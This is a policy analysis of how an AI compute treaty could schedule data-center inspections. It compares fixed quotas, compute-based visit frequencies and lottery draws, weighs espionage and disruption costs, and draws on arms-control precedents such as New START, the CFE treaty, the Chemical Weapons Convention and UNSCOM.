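The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Many other rich countries have very little. The Carnegie Endowment reported in June that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less compute than one Amazon site in Indiana, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major ones.

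China's share is uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of that of Colossus 2.

### What growth does to each rule

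A quota of 18 visits a year, the same as New START's, covers at most 36% of 50 declared facilities, 18% of 100, and 9% of 200. A rule of four visits per facility covers every facility, but the total rises from 200 visits to 400 and then 800. If the number of facilities grew as fast as the world's compute, it would go from 50 to 200 in about 17 months. It will probably take longer, because companies also expand existing sites.

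Expansion at existing sites shortens the time needed for a large run without changing coverage. At 40% utilization, Abilene would have needed 22 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP in September 2025 and less than three by November 2026. It counted as one facility on both dates, so a quota would have covered the same share of facilities, and a flat rule would still have prescribed four visits. Only a rule based on compute would have increased the number of visits to Abilene, from 16 a year to almost 130, to leave no gap long enough for a complete run.

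### Keeping a quota up to date

A treaty could index the quota to the number of declared facilities. At 18%, a state with 50 facilities would accept 9 visits, and one with 200 would accept 36. An index based on compute would also reflect expansion at existing sites, but a quota that started at 18 and rose 2.6-fold a year would reach 47 after one year, 122 after two and 316 after three. Few governments would accept an initial quota of 18 if it grew that fast. Negotiators could cap the quota, but coverage would start to fall again once it reached the cap.

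An index also needs recent data. If the quota for the whole year were based on compute on January 1, it would be 62% too low by the end of December at the current pace of growth. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states update their registers every 90 days. Recalculating the quota at each update would keep the shortfall to about 21%.

As with compute thresholds, the inspection quota should rise by default unless both sides agree to stop it. Governments might prefer to renegotiate it on a fixed schedule, since they would keep control of it, but compute would grow almost sevenfold between talks held two years apart. The state building fastest would also gain by stalling the talks, and the test ban negotiators argued about a quota for four years without agreeing on one.

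New facilities could have an initial inspection that does not count toward the quota. According to Baker, the IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities during and after construction, partly to ensure that the layout does not make violations easy to hide. In a data center, inspectors could record the rooms, cabling and power supply before the racks go in, and then check the first chips against the register. Later teams could compare the building with that record.

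Inspectors would usually have time to prepare. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating about 150 days after its roof is completed, and low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days. A converted building such as the first Colossus would give less warning because it already has a roof, although new cooling equipment and generators might be visible outside. The draft's 14 days' notice of chip transfers would give inspectors a last chance to schedule a visit.

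Late inspections would cost operators money. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $10 million per week of delay. Operators would want permission to start if inspectors missed a deadline, while rival states would want the chips to stay off until the visit. A firm deadline seems better if the inspectorate has enough staff to meet it. Without one, a shortage of inspectors would become an unofficial limit on construction. Expansions would need inspections too. If every doubling of capacity required one, Abilene would have needed about three in 14 months.

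States could also put their chips in fewer facilities. Baker notes that nuclear treaties, mostly bilateral ones, limited the number and size of certain buildings, which reduced the number of inspections needed. If a state merged 100 data centers into 50, a quota of 18 would cover 36% of its data centers instead of 18%.

Merging sites may not improve detection, though, because each merged site would have twice as many chips and could finish a banned run in half the time. Inspectors would visit it twice as often on average, but their chance of arriving during the run would be the same. Merging helps inspectors mainly if the chips keep records that remain after the run ends.

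Merging large sites would also take years. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a new American site takes 18 to 30 months to begin operating. A treaty that ordered large data centers to merge quickly would therefore force owners to switch off chips until the new buildings were ready. Small clusters are easier to move because they may fit into spare space elsewhere.

### Equal visits or equal coverage

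Suppose state A has 100 declared facilities and state B has 20, and A has seven times as much compute as B. The facility numbers are invented, but the compute ratio is about the same as between the United States and China. The table compares four ways to distribute visits.

| Rule | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits per facility in A | Visits per facility in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 visits per state | 18 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
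| Four visits per facility | 400 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Visits equal to 15% of facilities | 15 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 visits divided by compute | 88 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

With 18 visits each, inspectors can visit at most 18% of A's data centers and 90% of B's in a year. B would complain that inspectors could see nearly all of its data centers every year while more than 80 of A's went unvisited. If sites are chosen at random and a visit always reveals a violation, the penalty for cheating at one site must be more than 5.6 times the gain to deter A, but only 1.1 times the gain to deter B.

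A could object to the same rule for a different reason. Inspectors would probably spend their 18 visits on A's largest data centers, where its companies develop their most valuable models. The same number of visits to B would take them to many small sites with fewer secrets. A could argue that it was giving up more per visit than B.

Four visits per facility would give both states full coverage, but A would receive 400 visits a year, more than one a day. Its legislators would ask why foreign inspectors visited A five times as often as B. B would also have a complaint, because A has seven times the compute but would receive only five times the visits, so B would face 1.4 times as many visits per unit of compute.

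Staffing would also be unequal if the two states inspected each other. B, which has the smaller industry, would have to send 400 teams a year to A, while A would send only 80 to B. B would therefore need five times A's inspection capacity, and it might have fewer engineers to spare. An international inspectorate that all members paid for would remove this burden.

The state with more data centers will tend to favor equal quotas, and the state with fewer will want visits in proportion to the number of data centers. Equal quotas are easier to present to a legislature, but proportional visits are more defensible if the purpose is to give each state a similar chance of catching the other cheating. Under that reasoning, the state with more data centers accepts more visits because it has more places to cheat. Its government might not win that argument at home, where opponents could cite the equal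 quotas in New START as a precedent.

### Quotas that rise with declared holdings

European states once accepted proportional quotas under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Signed in 1990 by 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the treaty limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Baker counts it as one of only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements.

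Each state declared its "objects of verification", mainly military units and storage sites that held weapons the treaty limited. The inspection protocol set the number of inspections a state had to accept as a percentage of its declared objects. The percentage was 20% in the first 120 days, while inspectors checked the initial declarations, and 10% a year for the next three years, while states destroyed their surplus weapons. It was 20% again in another 120-day period to check what remained, and 15% a year after that. At the 15% rate, a state with 200 objects would have had to accept 30 inspections a year, and one with 20 would have had to accept three.

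For data centers, the 15% rule would give A 15 visits and B three. The quota would also rise with construction, doubling to 30 if A grew to 200 facilities. The higher percentage in the first four months is worth copying, since inspectors have the most to learn when they haven't seen any of the sites. At 20%, they would visit 20 of A's facilities and four of B's in that period.

Under the rule, a state would receive about one fewer inspection for every seven facilities it left off its register. This incentive to conceal mattered less with tanks. It is small compared with the risk of exposure, but it means that the more a state conceals, the lower its quota. If China left all its smuggled chips off the register, and these were a third of its compute, as in Epoch AI's median estimate, a quota based on compute would be a third too low.

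A quota based on the number of facilities would also favor owners of very large ones. If A merged its 100 data centers into 50, its quota would fall from 15 visits to seven or eight, even though it had as many chips as before. Splitting a site would bring more visits. This is useful against operators who want to stay below a size threshold, but it penalizes a country whose companies have good reasons to build small, such as a weak power grid.

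The European treaty could count units because armies have standard ones, such as regiments, that are roughly comparable from one army to another. Data centers vary far more, yet one with 1.5 million H100-equivalents and one with 1,000 would each add 0.15 visits to a state's quota. Basing quotas on compute would fix this and remove the incentive to merge sites. Dividing 100 visits in proportion to compute would give 88 to A and 12 to B. The inspectorate would still need a minimum quota for states with very little compute, because a country with a single small data center might otherwise go many years without a visit.

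### Data centers in other countries

A data center can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a company from a third. G42, an Emirati company, owns the Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates, which OpenAI is to use. Epoch AI lists the British company Nscale as the owner of a site in Portugal that Microsoft uses. Oracle owns a data center on the Indonesian island of Batam. The treaty would need a rule for which country's quota a visit to each of these sites counts against.

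Counting visits against the host country's quota is the most practical choice, because the host's laws apply on its territory and its officials issue the visas and can order a company to admit inspectors. But a small host might then have to accept many inspections because of foreign customers. Epoch AI projected in June that Stargate UAE would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. If the Emirates' quota depended on compute, this one site could multiply it within 13 months.

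Counting visits against the owner's country would relieve the host country but strain the owner country's quota. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If American companies had 100 facilities at home and 20 abroad, a quota of 18 would cover at most 15% of the 120, and each visit to a facility in Batam would leave one fewer for those in Texas. Owners could also set up local subsidiaries, and governments would argue about which country a company belonged to.

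Counting against the user's country would be the hardest rule to apply because, as Epoch AI notes, AI companies' rental arrangements for particular sites are often secret. Customers can also change while the chips stay in place. Anthropic, for example, now uses the first Colossus, which SpaceXAI owns.

The European treaty counted routine inspections of declared units against the state the units belonged to, even if they were stationed abroad. It counted challenge inspections against the state whose territory the inspectors searched. This made sense for armies, since a tank regiment in Germany could belong to the United States and take orders from Washington. A cloud company has looser ties to its government, so for data centers it makes more sense to count both kinds of inspection against the host state. The owner's government could still have a duty to make the company hand over usage records,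 since the host may have no power to obtain records kept abroad.

Under a host-based rule, no quota applies to data centers that owners build in countries outside the treaty. To close this gap, members would have to bar their companies from building there or require them to admit inspectors wherever they build. A per-facility frequency rule has no quotas, so nobody needs to decide whose quota a visit uses up. The inspectorate visits each site as often as its compute requires, wherever the site is. This is an advantage when so many data centers have foreign owners or customers, although the host still has to let the inspectors in.

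### Whether an inspectorate could keep up

Baker's 2023 comparison with the burden of nuclear safeguards counted both money and interruptions to work. It assumed rules that covered only compute-intensive AI development in data centers, and there is far more compute to inspect now than in 2023.

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, or about 11 for each of the 280 inspectors it had in 2021. The staffing figures in the table are based on the same rate for AI data centers. They are only a rough guide, because a visit to a large data center could take more work than an average nuclear inspection.

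| Worldwide schedule | Visits a year | Inspectors at the IAEA's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 visits to each of ten states | 180 | 17 |
| Four visits to each of 215 data centers | 860 | 80 |
| Four visits to each of 500 data centers | 2,000 | 190 |
| No gap long enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP | 6,300 | 590 |

An agency the size of the IAEA's inspectorate could easily carry out the first three schedules. For the last, applying the formula for compute-based frequencies to 50 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization gives about twice as many visits as the IAEA makes, wherever the chips are. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the number of visits would rise to about 16,000 the following year. If countries kept their current shares of compute, about 72% of the visits would be in the United States, or about 12 a day in the first year.

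Finding and training the 590 inspectors would be harder than paying for them, especially if their number had to grow 2.6-fold every year. If each inspector cost $1 million a year, including travel and equipment (an invented and generous figure), the total would be $590 million. The largest American technology companies will spend more than a thousand times as much, about $670 billion, on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

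Stationing inspectors at the largest sites would reduce the workload. Under the last schedule, Colossus 2 alone would need about 186 visits a year, which would occupy 17 inspectors. Keeping two inspectors on duty there around the clock would take a staff of about nine. At the IAEA's rate, resident inspection requires fewer staff than visits for data centers above roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026, five data centers exceeded that size, all of them in the United States.

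## Harassment, disruption and spying

If inspectors visited often enough to leave no gap long enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, about 12 teams a day would enter American data centers. The US government would want to know whether a rival was using the visits to burden leading American companies, how much computing time was lost, and what the inspectors had learned. Limiting the number of visits helps reduce harassment and lost computing time, but it does much less to prevent spying, because one visit to the right room can reveal a great deal.

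### Aiming visits at one company

A national quota limits the total burden on a country but lets the inspecting state choose which companies bear it. Suppose a country has 100 declared data centers, one company owns ten of them, and the quota is 18 visits (all invented numbers). The inspecting state could send every team to that company in the weeks before it finishes a new model. A rule of four visits per facility would prevent the company from being singled out, because a competitor with ten sites would receive the same 40 visits. However, those 40 visits are more than twice as many as the whole country would receive under the quota.

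Under a quota, the simplest protection is a limit on visits to any one facility. New START limited repeat visits to the same base. But a limit of two visits per site would still let all 18 teams go to a company with ten sites. A treaty for data centers would also need a limit per company, perhaps in proportion to its share of the country's compute.

With an annual maximum, an operator knows when it has had its last routine inspection of the year. If the maximum is two visits and the second comes by the end of June, the operator has time for three 60-day runs before the next routine inspection. A maximum of six visits in three years would allow the same average burden but reveal less about when the next visit could come. If the treaty sets an inspection frequency for each facility, that frequency can also be the maximum, as in the IAEA's table for reactors.

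Drawing sites by lot protects companies better. If a fair draw picked 18 of the 100 sites, the company with ten could expect about two visits, and the chance of five or more would be under 2%. A lottery can still favor the most tempting sites by giving larger data centers a higher chance of being drawn. Inspectors could no longer choose a site on a hunch, but they could still request a challenge inspection when they had grounds for suspicion.

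Two rival governments could run the draw together. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Once the inspectors have landed, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the site. Neither government can control the result, and the host gets no early warning.

Negotiators can also limit the length of a visit and the size of the team. New START allowed ten inspectors and, for most on-site work, at most 30 hours. Eighteen visits a year of that length total 22.5 days for a whole country. A site with a million H100-equivalents, which needs 126 visits a year under the compute formula, would have inspectors inside for more than 150 days a year at 30 hours each. Tight time limits also restrict what inspectors can check. Shavit assumed that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year for tampering, or about 40 chips per working day for a team of ten.

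### What a visit costs in computing time

Baker compared the cost of inspection interruptions in the nuclear industry with the likely cost for AI. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Assuming the average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is 0.4% × 2/365, or about 0.002% of gross world product. At a large facility, a full count of the nuclear material usually involves a shutdown and can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks.

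For AI, Baker assumed that a violation takes 10,000 chips for a year and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching it by examining chips at random. They would need to examine about 0.023% of the world's AI chips each year. If each examination takes 100 chips out of use for a day, the world loses 0.023% × 100/365, or about 0.006%, of its AI computing time. Baker made the extreme assumption that AI chips produce all of world product, so world product also falls by 0.006%, three times the nuclear figure. If AI instead produced 1% of world product, a share invented for illustration, the loss would be 0.00006%. Baker warns that these estimates are extremely rough and that costs could be much higher if inspectors had to interrupt chip factories.

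The result depends heavily on how small a violation inspectors must catch. Running at full speed for a year, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24, which 32 H100s could reach in a year, so inspectors would have to examine about 300 times as many chips. By Baker's method, the loss would then be about 2% of all AI computing time. If AI makes up 1% of world product, that is 0.02% of world product, ten times the nuclear figure.

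The disruption to a single data center depends mostly on how much of the site has to stop running. The table assumes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, where inspectors check 300 chips, each in a different server, on each visit.

| What stops for a day | Computing time lost with 1 visit a year | With 13 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 0.27% | 3.6% |
| 100 chips for each one checked | 0.08% | 1.1% |
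| One eight-chip server for each chip checked | 0.007% | 0.09% |

The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delaying a 100-megawatt data center by a year works out at about $1.4 million a day. At that rate, 13 one-day shutdowns of the whole facility would cost around $18 million a year, and 13 visits that stopped only the servers under examination would cost around $400,000. Those visits could cost more during a large training run, because the chips work in step and removing a few servers can stall the rest. Operators already face this problem when hardware fails.

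A quota of 18 visits limits the disruption even if every visit stops a whole site. Under a frequency rule, 126 full stops would shut the largest sites for a third of the year, so inspectors would have to work while most of the chips kept running. Negotiators could also cap the lost computing time directly. If the cap were 0.1% a year for the site in the table, inspectors could make one visit at Baker's 100 chips per check, or 15 if they stopped only one server per check. This cap would give inspectors good reason to find quicker methods.

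### Proof of compliance can expose weaknesses

The harm from exposed secrets is harder to estimate than the harm from lost computing time. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the risk of exposing secrets is the main reason states seldom agree to limit arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or out-arm the other. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement is possible.

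In their model, a state decides in each period whether to arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period, τ the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of trying. G is what the state gains if it succeeds, compared with its position after punishment. S is the value that the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war. Leaving out a factor that discounts the future, an agreement can deter secret arming if

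[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating becomes known. (In the model, a successful attempt always becomes known.) With the invented values S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.1, monitoring must catch at least a third of attempts if each has a 10% chance of success, and 88% if each has a 20% chance. A data center that can finish a banned run quickly therefore needs closer monitoring. Basing visit frequency on compute follows the same reasoning.

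But the level of monitoring, τ, also has an upper limit, which is lower when access gives the monitoring state a larger military advantage. Coe and Vaynman show that if access gave no such advantage, some level of monitoring would make an agreement possible no matter how great the temptation to cheat.

They find the same conflict in the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain's navy feared that inspections would reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen. A state that trails in AI might likewise resist inspections to hide how few working chips it has.

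How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what they have to check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning the material into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants, but checking the weapons ban might take them into many military bases. For AI, counting chips is more like checking production, and finding out what the chips compute is more like searching the bases.

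### What inspectors could learn about AI

Daley applies this argument to AI. The same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who wants to know whether a training run stayed below a limit may ask about chip inventories, connections, network traffic and what the chips are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading developer trains its models.

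Repeated visits increase the risk of spying, because a team that returns every month can see how fast a site is growing and what its owner has changed. A frequency rule sends the most visits to the largest data centers, which probably hold the most valuable secrets. An intelligence service free to choose sites under a quota would probably pick the same ones, but it would have fewer chances to visit them.

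Replacing visits with instruments does not remove the risk of spying. Daley points out that even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal the timing of a developer's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A state also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data that its rival stores today. Daley expects a loop in which fear of spying leads states to restrict access, the remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents a reason to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying.

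Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than trust their promise to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that anyone could do the same for frontier computing against a hostile state.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control altogether. They argue that computing time, model weights (a model's parameters) and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory in either case. They also expect China to cheat while American law forces American companies to comply. If they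 are right, inspections would expose real American work, while the US would see only the sites China chose to declare.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about inventory is a strong objection to a treaty on how people use AI models. It is weaker against a limit on training, since inspectors can count chips and the number of chips limits how fast a training run can go. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict controls on chips, including those already in use, which would require someone to keep track of them. Their warning about unequal compliance is harder to answer, and it is a reason to ensure that neither side reveals more than the checks require.

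### Iraq, Iran and the treaties with quotas

The best-documented case of spying through inspections comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. In early 1999, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. Newspapers reported that information from the operation had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reports that UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that his team had facilitated spying.

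In March 1999, the Washington Post described a second operation, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The operation reportedly took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected military communications unrelated to the commission's mandate (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). A White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not say whether UNSCOM had known (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

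A cap on visits would not have prevented the spying through UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, because the listening equipment stayed in the country. International control did not prevent it either. A UN panel later recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. An AI inspectorate would also be tempted to borrow experts, since it could not match the salaries of frontier developers.

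Iraq also shows that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, find that the visits Iraq blocked were mostly to presidential palaces and to the service that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that the programs continued. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion is hard to test, and Iraq was an extreme case because the UN had imposed the inspections and the United States was trying to overthrow the Iraqi government.

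Iran's accusations against the IAEA have much less support. After Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran accused the agency of supplying information for the attacks. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called such claims "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post. An Iranian lawmaker also alleged that inspectors had hidden surveillance microchips in their shoes, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). In November 2026, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies. The remarks quoted in Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) include no evidence, and the agency did not immediately respond.

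Before the Israeli attack, Grossi accused Iran of secretly obtaining and studying confidential IAEA documents, and an agency report cited "conclusive evidence", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*. An AI inspectorate would have a similar problem with spying, because its register would list the location of every declared chip in the world.

A law that took effect in July 2025 requires Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve every IAEA inspection, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). A year later, Grossi and an Iranian diplomat publicly disagreed about whether inspectors could visit enrichment sites before a final peace deal with the United States, according to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*. The attacks on Iran may explain these restrictions better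 than any belief that inspectors are spies. Inspection quotas and visit-frequency rules are of little use once a host has decided that inspectors work for an enemy.

Evidence about harassment under treaties with quotas is harder to interpret. New START's official tallies include visits but not complaints, so they don't show whether either side considered a visit abusive.

### Shielding what inspectors need not see

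Under managed access, the host may cover or remove sensitive items as long as inspectors can still check what the treaty requires. The negotiators of the INF Treaty solved a similar problem. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" at missile-related sites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, partly because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The United States later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides came to see the risk to their secrets as mild.

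Companies, like governments, need reassurance. Belfield notes that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against verification under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors could protect such secrets at data centers by looking only at randomly chosen chips or racks.

On such a visit, the operator could cover screens and cabling, lead the team along a fixed route and open only the racks that inspectors had chosen at random. A covered area could also hide undeclared chips, so the operator would have to show in some other way that it contains none, such as with a power measurement showing that the area draws too little electricity to run a rack.

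Baker is fairly optimistic that states would accept this kind of access. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States also let inspectors come physically close to sensitive material. These precedents are most useful for counting chips, since a serial number reveals almost nothing about a model. Checking what the chips have computed requires evidence about the work itself, and screens and fixed routes cannot hide the secrets in that evidence. A government might therefore accept monthly visits to count chips but refuse even one to examine its training records, unless something like Cankaya's isolated computer could keep their contents private.

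## Rules that combine quotas and facility frequencies

A treaty could set visit frequencies for the data centers able to finish a banned training run quickly, and a national quota for the rest. Governments already accept a similar mix for chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that companies with legitimate uses for dangerous chemicals are not helping to make weapons.

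### The chemical precedent

The convention divides chemical sites into classes by risk. Schedule 1 lists chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little other use. Every declared facility that produces them is open to inspection, according to UK government guidance (2016). Schedule 2 lists chemicals with limited commercial uses that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, and Schedule 3 lists ones that industry makes in large quantities. The lowest-risk class covers other plants that make organic chemicals, whose equipment a state might adapt to make weapons.

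The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* comes close to setting an inspection frequency for each plant. A new plant receives its first inspection within a year of being declared. On that visit, inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals are, how much the plant stores and can produce, and how easily its staff could switch to making weapons. The state and the OPCW then normally sign an agreement that specifies how often inspectors will return. The convention allows at most two visits a year and sets no minimum.

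For the two lower-risk classes, inspectors choose sites by lottery under a national cap. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* limits a state to three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. The *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* contains the same limit, which applies to the two classes combined.

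| Class of plant | Most visits to one site a year | National cap | Minimum notice | Usual maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 2 | None | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 and other plants | 2 | 3 + 5% of sites, or 20 if lower | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A state with 20 sites in the capped classes can receive at most four visits a year, enough for 20% of them, and a state with 100 can receive eight, enough for 8%. The cap stops rising once it reaches 20 visits, at 340 sites, so inspectors can visit at most 2% of the sites in a state with 1,000. Challenge inspections do not count toward the cap.

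Figures from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention show both kinds of rule in use. In 2013, India received 27 inspections, of which 19 were in the capped classes, seven were at Schedule 2 sites and one was at a Schedule 1 site. It received 20 visits in the capped classes in both 2014 and 2017, a number the formula allows only for a country with at least 340 declared sites. United States regulations, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), also state the maximum of 20.

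### Drawing the plants

The lottery favors riskier plants. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes how staff score each of the lowest-risk plants. A plant scores higher if it makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons, and lower if inspectors have visited it in the past ten years. Output also affects the score, but plants that make 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year get more weight than larger ones. Data centers differ because a larger one can always finish a training run sooner.

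Staff then sort each country's uninspected plants into three equal groups by score. Under the 2011 method, 85% of the visits to uninspected plants go to the top group, 10% to the middle group and 5% to the bottom group, so even the least suspicious plant has some chance of a visit. Inspectors also return to some plants they have already inspected.

Within each group, half of a country's chance of selection depends on its number of plants, n, using the formula 1 + √n/2. A country with 100 plants in the group gets six points and one with four plants gets two, so having 25 times as many plants earns only three times as many points. The other half depends on the plants' risk scores, using a similar square root. The formula is designed to spread visits among countries, so inspectors visit a smaller share of the plants in countries with large industries.

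The lottery steers visits toward riskier plants. In the plan for 2022, the highest-scoring plants made up 22% of those open to inspection and received 40% of the visits, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). Nearly all of this effect comes from sorting plants into groups, because the score makes little difference to a plant's chances within its group. Luck also matters a great deal. Countries with 105 to 160 plants could expect two to nine visits that year.

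### What members argue about

Under a guideline from OPCW members, at least half of the countries with inspectable sites should receive a visit each year, and preferably 60%. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53%. Some members have complained that inspectors return to the same plants too soon, and the OPCW changed the lottery in 2019 to make quick repeat visits less likely.

These two goals are hard to reconcile. By 2022, three-quarters of the countries had almost no uninspected plants left, so visiting many countries meant returning to plants that inspectors had already seen. Meanwhile, four countries each had between 50 and 350 uninspected plants in each of the three groups. A country at the top of that range would have about 1,000 in total, and inspectors would need about 50 years to see them all at the maximum of 20 visits a year.

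The cap adds to the imbalance. In some countries, the 2022 lottery picked more plants than the cap allowed, and the OPCW moved the extra visits to other countries. The correlation between a country's number of plants and its number of visits fell from 0.98 in the draw to 0.89 in the final plan. Asian countries had 59% of the plants but were due 51% of the visits. An AI treaty that copied this practice would move visits from the countries with the most data centers to those with the fewest. Inspectors could instead make the extra visits in the same country the following year.

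Members also disagree about the total number of inspections, which depends on the budget. In November 2025, they approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India wanted 241 in both years. The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) describes 241 as the normal number before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the delegation had argued a month earlier that members could pay for it without increasing the budget. Britain also supports the higher number (UK government, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026).

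Few of the extra visits could have gone to India's lower-risk plants, which had already received 19 in the first eleven months of 2024. The delegation gave a different reason for wanting more visits, saying that inspections are part of the organization's core mandate. Whatever the reason, a country that receives many inspections was asking for more, so governments do not always treat visits as a burden.

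### A combined rule for data centers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry, but they do not propose its cap or any number of visits. A combined rule for data centers could have these parts:

- Inspectors stay permanently at any site that could finish a banned run within days.
- Other large sites receive monthly visits on average, at random times.
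- Medium and small sites share a national pool of three visits plus 5% of their number, up to 20, and inspectors draw the sites by lot.
- Initial inspections of new sites and challenge inspections do not count toward the pool.

The convention is a precedent for this structure but not for the monthly visits, since no chemical plant in the table's three classes can receive more than two routine visits a year. It also gives too much notice, because an operator with five days' warning could finish or pause a training run and might bring in chips from another site to fill gaps in the register. Inspectors at a chemical plant can test samples for traces of a banned substance, but a data center without trustworthy records may have no traces to find.

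The convention's timetable would also be too slow. Inspections of the lowest-risk plants began only in its fourth year, while inspectors gave priority to first visits at Schedule 2 plants. Starting with the riskiest sites makes sense for AI, but the world's computing capacity would grow about 18-fold at its current pace during a three-year wait to inspect the rest. A year's delay before the first inspection of a new site would be even worse, because a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish 12 runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

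Negotiators could copy the convention's practice of setting a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration. For the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant must be declared if it handles more than 1 kilogram a year, but inspectors visit only if it handles more than 10. An AI treaty could require declaration at 16 H100-equivalents and make only sites above, say, 160 eligible for inspection. The convention also considers a Schedule 2 plant's activity over the previous three years, so an owner cannot escape inspection by cutting production for a few months. An AI treaty could likewise maintain a data center's visit frequency for a year or two after some of its chips are removed.

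### Three rules compared

State A again has 100 declared data centers and state B has 20. Suppose A has 10 large, 30 medium and 60 small sites, and B has 2 large, 6 medium and 12 small. Large sites have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, medium sites have at least 10,000, and small sites have fewer. All these numbers are invented.

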